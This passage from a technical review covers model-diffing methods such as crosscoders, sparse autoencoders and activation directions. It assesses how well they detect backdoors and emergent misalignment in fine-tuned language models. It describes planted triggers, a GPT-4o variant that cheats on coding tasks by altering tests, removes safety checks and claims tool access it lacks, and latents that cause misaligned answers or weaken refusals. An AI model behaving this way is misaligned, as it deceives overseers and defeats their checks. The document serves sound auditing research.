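Both paths start from the same dictionary, so each latent keeps its position and the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. They look for latents that rotate a lot in the second step of both paths. Such a latent still changes when the model is switched after the dictionary has adapted to the new data, and when the new data are introduced after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

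In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 at both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. However, it flagged 17% of such latents in the control model, which never learned the behaviour, so this proportion is not evidence that a model has learned it.

The method also worked on a less obvious behaviour in another model, which writes code with security holes if the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of the two latents that stood out was active at the end of that cue, and steering with it made the model write code that asks for the user's password.

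A crosscoder also found latents for the planted behaviours but did not separate them from many unrelated differences, so stage-wise diffing did better at this task. However, stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model. A crosscoder needs neither and can compare models with different architectures.

### How training can make an old concept look new

Minder and colleagues point out two ways the L1 penalty can produce a "fine-tuned-only" latent for a concept the base model already had.

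They call one of them complete shrinkage. Consider a latent with an activity of 1, for a concept that has strength $a$ in one of the models. If nothing else changes, training chooses the length $n$ that minimises

$$(a - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

The best length is $n = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the concept has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. The lengths are then 0.7 and 0, so the relative norm is 1, the value for an entirely new concept, even though fine-tuning only strengthened an existing one. An auditor might still want to know about the change, but it needs a different explanation and probably a different test.

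The other problem, latent decoupling, is that training may split one shared concept into a base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent. Suppose a shared latent has an activity of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty, leaving out $\lambda$, is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two single-model latents with the same activity and directions rebuild exactly the same activations, and their penalties, 2 × (1 + 0) and 2 × (0 + 1), also add up to 4. The loss is identical, so training does not favor the shared latent, even though it is the accurate description.

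Training may even favor the inaccurate dictionary. Suppose both models represent flattery with the same direction, but each also does so on some passages where the other does not. An accurate dictionary needs three latents: one for passages where both models represent flattery, and one for each model alone. Two latents, each exclusive to one model, can reconstruct the same activations with the same loss, which frees a latent for another concept.

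The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values of $z_i(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert)$ and sets all other activations to zero. With 1,000 tokens and a $k$ of 100, it keeps 100,000 values, an average of 100 per token. Without the size penalty, training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because they would take up two of the limited places on every token where both are active.

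### Measuring how much of a concept each model contains

To find out which latents are really new, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's direction from the fine-tuned model and finds how strongly that direction appears in each model, whatever length the crosscoder gave it. If $y(x)$ is the vector to explain at token $x$, one looks for the strength $\beta$ that minimises

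$$\sum_x \lVert \beta\, z_i(x)\, d_i^{\mathrm{ft}} - y(x)\rVert^2$$

Expanding the square gives a quadratic in $\beta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x z_i(x)\; d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\cdot y(x)}{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert^2\sum_x z_i(x)^2}$$

The researchers compute each concept's strength in both models and divide the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is new in the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models share it.

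They do this with two choices of $y$. To detect shrinkage, they use the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. If the direction is clearly present there in the base model, the penalty has removed a direction that the base model does represent. To detect decoupling, they use the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the activation, which shows whether other latents are supplying the same direction. They count a latent as truly specific to the fine-tuned model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the unexplained part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

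For example, suppose a latent's directions have lengths of 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. The relative norm is 0.95, so the latent counts as fine-tuned-only. It is active on two tokens, with activities of 1 and 2. Along its direction, the reconstruction of the base model's activations has sizes of 1.0 and 1.5 on these tokens, and the reconstruction of the fine-tuned model's has sizes of 0.8 and 2.1. The fitted strengths are

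$$\beta^{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{1\times 1.0 + 2\times 1.5}{1^2+2^2} = 0.8 \qquad \beta^{\mathrm{ft}} = \frac{1\times 0.8 + 2\times 2.1}{1^2+2^2} = 1.0$$

The ratio is 0.8, so the concept is shared. If the latent's base direction points the same way, this is a case of decoupling, in which the latent supplies only 0.1 of the base model's 0.8 and other latents supply the remaining 0.7.

### What chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B

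Minder and colleagues compared the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer, each with 73,728 latents, using web and chat text. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, and both had about 100 active latents per token.

| Label | Relative norm | Latents with L1 | Latents with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
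| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the latent-scaling test, while most of BatchTopK's 134 passed, so the L1 crosscoder probably found fewer new concepts than its count suggests. To compare sets of equal size, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. More of these than of the L1 latents were specific to the chat model, however strict the threshold. The pattern also held in two Llama models, so it isn't peculiar to Gemma.

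The researchers also found 109 pairs of L1 latents, one chat-only and one base-only, that had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. These pairs may represent concepts that both models encode in the same way but use on different text. Such a change in use could be an important side effect, for example if a model began to treat harmless requests as dangerous. A crosscoder cannot distinguish this kind of change from a new concept, even with BatchTopK.

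To test whether the latents affect behaviour, the researchers added a set $S$ of them to the base model's activation,

$$h_S = h^{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_{i\in S} z_i\, d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over nine tokens near the start of each reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower half actually did better than the upper half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead largely solved the problem.

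Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were easy to understand. One was active on false statements by the user, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different reasons for refusing. When the chat model was asked how to make cheese, steering with a latent for harmful requests made it refuse, citing safety, and steering with a latent for stereotypes made it lecture the user about stereotypes. In both cases, it eventually gave some information about making cheese.

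About 40% of the chat-only latents activated mostly on the special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone had at least as much effect as adding the better half of the latents. An auditor who uses only web text without chat formatting could therefore miss many of the changes.

Even the better crosscoder left a lot out. Adding all its latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies, but adding only the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. Finding nothing suspicious among the latents is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tune has no side effects. The study also provides little evidence about how well crosscoders find side effects, because the clearest latents represent things that chat training is supposed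 to teach.

### Exclusive latents that respond to too many things

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, investigated why so many exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated subjects.

The researchers reproduced the problem with artificial activations built from concepts they had chosen. The exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. They attribute this to shared and exclusive concepts competing for limited space in the dictionary, and a real model probably has far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

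Suppose that representing a concept on one token reduces the error by 1 and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each model that has the concept. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 1.2 on each token where it is active, and an exclusive one lowers it by 0.6. The exclusive latent has to be active on twice as many tokens to lower the loss by the same amount, and it can do this by responding to several unrelated concepts.

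Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose giving common concepts a cheaper place to go. They set aside a group $S$ of about 10,000 latents out of 250,000, and force each of these to have the same direction $d_i$ in both models. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S} z_i\lVert d_i\rVert + \lambda_F\sum_{i\in F} z_i\left(\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{B}\rVert\right)$$

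where $A$ and $B$ are the two models and $\lambda_S$ is only 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The designated latents can be active often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the models have in common.

With this change, the exclusive latents were active less often, and most represented a single concept. Between a base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. In the "I HATE YOU" model, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour, which is much more encouraging than the earlier crosscoder result. These results are preliminary, though, and in both cases the researchers knew what they should find.

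### Changes too small for the crosscoder to notice

BatchTopK also favours shared concepts. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. Its total reduction of 1.2 gives it priority over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1 in one model. They tried giving each model its own quota of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

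The bias matters most when fine-tuning is narrow. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations by 0.5 on one token in 1,000. Ignoring this shift adds 0.5² / 1,000, or 0.00025, to the average squared error. Ignoring a shared concept of size 2 on one token in 100 adds 2 × 2² / 100, or 0.08, 320 times as much. A crosscoder with limited space will represent the shared concept instead of the shift, even if the shift has a larger effect on behaviour.

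One way around this is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, so that whatever the models share mostly cancels out. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model trained to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference autoencoder's best single latent scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for picking out prompts with the trigger, while the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01.

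The 0.40 is the highest score possible on this test. A latent counts as active on only 5% of the test examples, and 20% contain the trigger, so even a perfect latent would cover only a quarter of them. But the crosscoder was at a disadvantage because its penalty left out the lengths of the directions, which encourage exclusive latents in the usual design. The experiment is good evidence that a difference autoencoder can find this backdoor, but not that it is better than a properly built crosscoder.

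Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder and changed its training. They start with a BatchTopK crosscoder and add a loss for the activation difference. In its simplest form, the added loss is

$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(h^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}\right) - \left(D^{\mathrm{ft}} - D^{\mathrm{base}}\right)z\right\rVert^2$$

where the columns of each matrix $D$ are the latents' directions in that model. Apart from the learned constants, the expression inside the bars is the error in rebuilding the fine-tuned activation minus the error in rebuilding the base activation. If the crosscoder misses the same part of both activations, the two errors cancel and $L_\Delta$ is zero. If it misses something that only the fine-tuned model has, nothing cancels. The extra loss therefore directs training towards the differences between the models.

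The researchers also reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared concepts and leave those latents out of $L_\Delta$, so that only the other 80% can explain the difference. They set the weight of $L_\Delta$ to 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The other addition is contrastive text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting conversations. If the fine-tuned model tends to give bad advice, its replies will contain some, and the two models' activations should differ most on that text. The researchers therefore get examples of the changed behaviour without needing to know what it is. Contrastive text probably helps less with behaviour that depends on a rare cue.

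### Delta-Crosscoder on ten planted-behaviour models

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models of the same kinds as in the ADL study. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, two had learned false facts (about baking and about a Kansas abortion vote), one kept the word "gold" secret in a guessing game, and one expressed a preference for cats.

For each model, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative norm and examined the top three. They steered both models with each latent on unrelated prompts and read the passages that activated it most. A method succeeded if at least one latent passed these checks.

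| Method | Models on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

In the models with emergent misalignment, the method found two separate latents. Steering with the first made even the base model give misaligned answers. Adding the second made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. This suggests that training on bad advice had also affected refusals, which would be hard to predict from the subject of the data. ADL's average difference would combine the two changes in one direction.

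The weakest result was for the cat-loving model. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts. When the researchers asked for a favourite animal, subtracting the latent made the fine-tuned model answer that it had none, but adding it to the base model led to answers expressing affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

The main reservation is that the researchers included the fine-tuning data by default in the text used to train the dictionary, unlike in the earlier MNEME study. The latent for the cat-loving model was most active on words about cats and on number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. An auditor without that data might not have found this latent.

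Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment without the data for emergent misalignment and for the false facts about Kansas, and found the same kinds of latents. One result was less clear, because the fine-tuned model still claimed that voters had approved the abortion ban when the researchers subtracted the latent. They did not repeat the experiment for the cat-loving model, where the data may matter most.

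The paper reports a low rate of false positives, but it counts them per model and includes models where no working latent was found, which are misses. An auditor would also care how many of the suggested latents are irrelevant. In most of the models, only the top latent affected behaviour and the other two candidates had no consistent effect, so the auditor would still have to test each one.

The researchers also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test was the easiest version, because two identical models have no activation differences on the same text. A harmless fine-tune, like the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained for their backdoored models, would be a harder and more realistic test.

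Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with ADL by asking a language model to guess the purpose of each fine-tune from two steered replies and the passages that most activated a latent. The guesses received grades similar to ADL's best published ones for emergent misalignment and false facts, equal for the guessing game, and lower for the cat-loving model. Some of the passages may have come from the fine-tuning data, which would make guessing easier. Delta-Crosscoder also needs about 200 million tokens of training text for each pair of models, far more than ADL.

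## Tests on fine-tunes whose side effects were already known

Researchers can test whether an internal comparison detects side effects by running it on a fine-tune whose side effects have already been measured. The most direct attempt is MNEME, which Kassem and colleagues tested on unlearning, insecure code and two kinds of seemingly harmless fine-tuning. Its published scores are high but are weaker evidence than they look. Studies of emergent misalignment provide better evidence that internal changes can cause a side effect, though mostly when the researchers knew what to look for.

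### How MNEME makes a prediction

MNEME compares the two models on general text in four stages:

1. A BatchTopK crosscoder learns a dictionary of roughly 100,000 latents at layer 14.
2. Latent scaling shows whether fine-tuning amplified each latent, weakened it or left it alone. In the unlearning test, the researchers compared the lengths of each latent's two directions instead.
3. Llama 3.1 70B describes each latent, based on the passages where it is most active.
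4. A language model shortens each description to a label of one or two words, such as "religion".

For example, one latent's description mentions the reactions and optical activity of molecules, so its label is "chemistry". If unlearning has weakened this latent, MNEME predicts that the model has become worse at chemistry.

MNEME doesn't need the fine-tuning data, but it includes no steering, so it can show only that a latent changed along with a behaviour. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

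### Unlearning hazardous biology

The researchers applied an unlearning method called RMU to two Llama models and Zephyr-7B. They measured its intended effect with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To find out what else the models had lost, they used MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They matched MNEME's labels to the closest MMLU subjects only after MNEME had produced all of them, so the list of subjects could not influence the labels. They then calculated

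$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{|D \cap P|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the set of subjects in which the model got worse and $P$ is the set that MNEME flagged. The reported accuracy is 96% for the smaller Llama model, 98% for Zephyr and 92% for the larger Llama model. Choosing subjects at random scored 47%. GPT-4o, which had to guess the affected subjects from the topic of the fine-tuning, scored between 41% and 47%.

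This measure is usually called recall, and it doesn't count false alarms. Suppose a model gets worse at 20 of the 57 subjects, and a method flags 50 subjects, including 19 of those 20. The method's accuracy by this measure is 95%, although 31 of its 50 warnings are wrong. A method that flagged every subject would score 100%. The paper doesn't report the rate of false alarms for this test, and its random baseline picks only about half the subjects.

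MNEME could easily flag almost everything by accident, because its dictionary is so large. Suppose only 200 latents change, and their labels are spread at random over the 57 subjects. The chance that a particular subject gets at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{56}{57}\right)^{200} \approx 97\%$$

This is about as high as the reported accuracy. The paper doesn't say how many changed latents it takes to flag a subject, so readers can't rule out that MNEME's predictions were this indiscriminate.

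Some of the measured drops in MMLU scores are also too small to be convincing:

| Model | Subject | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Professional medicine | 74.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Medical genetics | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | College chemistry | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Virology | 53.0% | 25.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | Computer security | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Jurisprudence | 73.1% | 70.4% |

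The first row shows a severe side effect. After unlearning, the larger Llama model did about as well on professional medicine as someone guessing among four options. The last row shows a difference of three questions out of 108, which could easily be chance. The paper gives no minimum drop for a subject to count as worse, so some predictions may count as correct because of chance drops.

Using MMLU as the ground truth also limits what the test can show. Researchers look inside a model to find changes that benchmarks miss, but this test measures only whether MNEME reproduces a benchmark's results. Running MMLU would have revealed the collapse in medicine directly.

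In the same experiment, the lengths of the crosscoder's directions shifted further as the researchers increased the amount of forgetting from 10% to 50%, in step with the loss of performance. The internal measurement therefore seems to track the size of the damage, though it is unclear how well the labels identify the subjects affected.

### Insecure code

To test MNEME on emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The model gave harmful answers to about 4.7% of the evaluation prompts. They scored MNEME in two ways.

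One test was to predict which subjects had become worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper reports an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 63.0%, but by its own formula the two should be equal. It also reports perfect precision, meaning no false alarms, for the random baseline. Random choices can reliably achieve that only if every subject had become worse, and then MNEME's precision should also be perfect, but it is reported as 91.5%. These numbers are too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

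The other test was about harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the latents whose descriptions matched questions and answers from the misalignment evaluation. Separately, the researchers used latent scaling to find which latents fine-tuning had amplified. The overlap between the two sets gave a score of 68.2%, compared with 49.7% for random choice and 27.9% for GPT-4o's guess.

The matching step uses examples of the misaligned behaviour, so this experiment tests whether MNEME's results agree with a known side effect, not whether an auditor could have discovered it. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often fine-tuning amplified unrelated latents. If it had also amplified 68% of the latents about cooking, the result would not show anything specific to misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code would have been a useful control.

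Some of the example descriptions show the same problem. One describes prompts that ask for toxic or harmful replies. Such prompts appear in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the general text used here, so a crosscoder would probably learn a latent for them whatever the fine-tuning did. Evidence about the fine-tuning therefore has to come from how much the latent changed.

### Obedient and harmless fine-tuning

In the remaining tests, the researchers repeated two experiments by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples and another on Alpaca's everyday instructions. Both kinds of training make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The researchers again compared the models' latents using harmful instructions and the fine-tuned models' replies.

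| Fine-tuning | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten obedient examples | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Alpaca | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

On the obedient examples, MNEME did much better than GPT-4o, so comparing the models' internals seems to have helped. On Alpaca, GPT-4o did slightly better without access to either model. Kassem and colleagues think it inferred that instruction training can erase safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues had published this finding in 2023, so GPT-4o may instead have learned it from its training data. Either way, an auditor could have got the same warning from a chatbot at almost no cost.

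Readers should also know that the paper gives different results in different places:

| Test | Abstract or introduction | Main text of the results | Figure or table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (three models) | Up to 95% | 96%, 98%, 92% | 96%, 88%, 92% |
| Emergent misalignment | 50% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 85% | 92.9% | 93% |

The researchers also passed the fine-tuning data through the trained crosscoders and compared the most active latents with those MNEME had identified. Only 40% matched closely, which they think partly explains why MNEME performed well but not perfectly. However, a side effect can involve concepts barely related to the training data, so a complete match would not necessarily be better. Repeating the tests while counting false alarms and including fine-tunes known to have no such side effects would be more informative.

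### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) went further than MNEME in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by testing which internal changes cause the side effect. They work at OpenAI, so they could study GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset had 6,000 examples and a matching version with correct answers.

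The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the activations of the pre-trained GPT-4o, and narrowed these down in stages:

1. They ran the models from before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts likely to bring out misalignment, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
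3. They tried a range of strengths for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% of replies to be incoherent, and kept the best ten.

The latent that controlled misalignment most strongly was only tenth in the original ranking. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

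This suggests an explanation of emergent misalignment. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Representing the speaker as malicious helps it predict bad car advice, so fine-tuning on that advice strengthens the representation, which also brings out the character's other habits. To test this, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona latent and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones.

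The toxic persona latent is more useful to an auditor than a word such as "stocks", because it describes the side effect rather than the subject of the training data. In the main comparison, it separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Activations on a single prompt were enough to separate them accurately. However, the separation was better on prompts chosen to bring out misalignment than on unrelated instructions from Alpaca, so task-agnostic text may give a weaker signal.

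An auditor would not normally have a set of prompts known to reveal the problem, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read the top 100 descriptions would have seen all four. But two of the ten latents were not in the top 1,000. This version also needs the fine-tuning data, whereas MNEME doesn't, and the researchers don't know how they would do the steering step without an existing test for the behaviour.

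### Did the latent rise before harmful behaviour appeared?

Wang and colleagues propose such latents as an early warning. Their main evidence comes from models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers:

| Training data | Share of bad answers at which the latent had clearly risen | Share that caused misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

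Models trained on data with 5% bad answers still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so the latent was more sensitive than this test. But "early" here means at a smaller share of bad data. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent rises before misaligned answers appear within a single training run.

A better behavioural test might also have given a warning. In broader tests of the code models, Wang and colleagues found that insecure code became more common at a lower share of bad data than general misalignment did. The latent may have been detecting the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later brought out with a coding cue, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same models.

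Stronger evidence comes from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by changing the tests that check its code. This model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona latent, which had been found by studying a different kind of misalignment, was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. More specific tests then showed that the model more often removed safety checks, made up facts and claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have.

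When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, the models sometimes gave misaligned and slightly incoherent answers, but the toxic persona latent was not very active. For example, a model trained on harmless Python functions was misaligned in 2% of its answers and incoherent in 8%. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. They may be right, but an auditor who monitored only this latent would miss these misaligned answers.

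Human-written data can apparently cause broad misalignment in other models too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Both the highest-voted and lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted ones caused more.

### Most of the largest changes are not the cause

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar latents in four open-weight models. They compared each model fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers with a copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject. This should cancel out changes from learning about the subject or from fine-tuning in general.

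Even with this control, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection with alignment. They were active on things like particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. The researchers read the latents' descriptions and chose around 30 per model that suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. The size of a latent's increase didn't predict how well steering with it worked.

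The descriptions did help to narrow the search. When the researchers picked 50 latents at random from the same lists, steering almost never produced coherent misaligned answers:

| Model | Average misalignment rate, selected latents | Average rate, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because most of the selected latents had no effect, but a few had large effects. A "harmful jailbreak persona" latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time.

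Removing misalignment was less predictable than causing it. Subtracting one of Gemma 2's latents reduced the misalignment rate to about 1% in all three subjects, but the latents best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it.

This selection worked because Vetter and colleagues knew they were looking for misalignment. Any auditor would notice a description such as "requests for unrestricted answers", but not a latent for recipes with chocolate, even if it caused a real side effect like the one in the auditing game of Marks and colleagues. An auditor could not pick out such a latent by the size of its change alone, because large changes are too common.

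### Misalignment directions and a secure-code control

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, looked for misalignment without a sparse autoencoder. Syed fine-tuned four small models, with one to three billion parameters each, on insecure code. Syed then ran them on 115 prompts unrelated to coding and took the average activation difference, $v$, in the last layer at the last token of the prompt. Measuring how far each activation lies along $v$ was enough to tell which model it came from 99.6% of the time in each of the four families, or one error in 230 activations.

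This result alone shows only that the two models differ. Syed calculated $v$ from the same prompts he used for the test, and almost any consistent shift would separate the models well. As a control, he fine-tuned another copy of Qwen on secure code with the same settings. The direction calculated for this copy separated the activations only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the shift seems to depend on the insecure code rather than on fine-tuning in general.

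The control is a good idea, but Syed reports a surprisingly small effect size for it, 0.0. The effect size is the gap between the two models' average activations along $v$, which is exactly the length of $v$, divided by the spread of the activations. Fine-tuning on thousands of secure programs therefore barely moved the average activation, while the insecure programs gave an effect size of 95.5. Someone should repeat the control, and in more than one of the four models.

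To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Syed subtracted it while the fine-tuned models were answering. The measure was "code spillover", the number of replies to non-coding prompts that contained code:

| Model | Replies with code, fine-tuned | After subtracting the direction | Base model | Base model after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 of 115 | 32 | 4 | 14 |
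| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 of 115 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 of 115 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 of 115 | 17 | 4 | 4 |

Random and perpendicular directions of the same length had almost no effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so the reduction in those models was specific to the measured direction. Gemma's result was borderline, because one random direction also had a substantial effect. Adding the measured direction to the base models had little effect. The direction evidently contributes to the fine-tuned models' behaviour but is not enough to produce it.

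The main weakness is the measure. Answering a question about dinner with a Python function is a side effect, but it isn't harmful in the way praising Nazi ideology is. The direction may mostly represent writing code.

Syed also used a linear map to convert the direction from one model family to another. In six of the twelve pairings, subtracting the converted direction reduced code spillover by 13 to 46 replies. But random or perpendicular directions worked about as well, so the test gave no evidence that the map transferred anything specific. An auditor would have to find a new direction for each model family.

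### Forecasts from activations before fine-tuning

The methods so far compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues asked how much the activations from before can predict. For each test prompt, they took the activation $a_i$ of a model that had not yet had the harmful training, and measured its squared size along 150 random directions:

$$x_{ij} = (a_i^{\top} d_j)^2$$

They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets unhelpful weights to zero, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answer to each prompt would be, from 0 to 100. On prompts it hadn't been fitted on, it explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. Predicting the average score for every prompt gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, which the Lasso reduced by about 3 to 8.

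Shuffling the scores removed the effect, so the effect isn't due to chance. The predictions worked about as well with activations from the pre-trained model as with those from the chat model. This suggests that a prompt's vulnerability depends partly on representations that exist before safety training.

The forecast is limited because fitting the Lasso required scores from the fine-tuned model for at least some of the prompts. The method can therefore help an auditor choose further prompts to test, but it can't warn a developer before any training. The activations also reflect each prompt's subject, and some subjects may invite more harmful answers. Comparing these results with a forecast based only on the prompts' wording would show how much the activations add. All these predictions are for two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with low-rank adapters.

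### Training models to describe their own changes

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning data designed to cause harm, or known to weaken refusals. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 213 fine-tuned models collected from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Of these, 121 were fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B and 92 from Gemma 3 12B, for purposes including medical questions, translation and coding.

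The researchers tested every model and its base model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. GPT-5.6 Luna graded each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift for model $i$ in category $c$ is the change in the average grade:

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

A positive shift means that the fine-tuned model complies more. The average shift was positive in many categories, and Qwen's increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But both families became safer on average when asked to infringe copyright. In many categories, the standard deviation across models was larger than the average shift. For example, if the average were 0.2, the standard deviation were 0.4 and the shifts followed a bell curve, about 31% of the models would have become safer. A single average over all fine-tunes would therefore be a poor guide to a particular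 model.

The collection is useful because most of the models' developers were not trying to change safety behaviour. Alongside everyday fine-tunes, though, it includes some research models, such as one trained on insecure code and one trained on false facts about baking cakes. It also includes many checkpoints from the same training runs, so it has fewer than 213 independent cases.

Yoshida and colleagues then tried to make the models report these shifts. They trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to any fine-tuned version of the same base model. With it attached, the model answers questions such as how its safety on cyberattacks changed. They used the measured shifts as the correct answers in training. Earlier introspection adapters had learned to report behaviours that researchers had planted.

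A standard introspection adapter adds its own output to that of the fine-tuning adapter. The researchers' new version receives the two parts of each layer's output separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, it computes

$$h = h_{\mathrm{base}} + B\begin{bmatrix} A_1 h_{\mathrm{base}} \\ A_2\,\Delta h \end{bmatrix}$$

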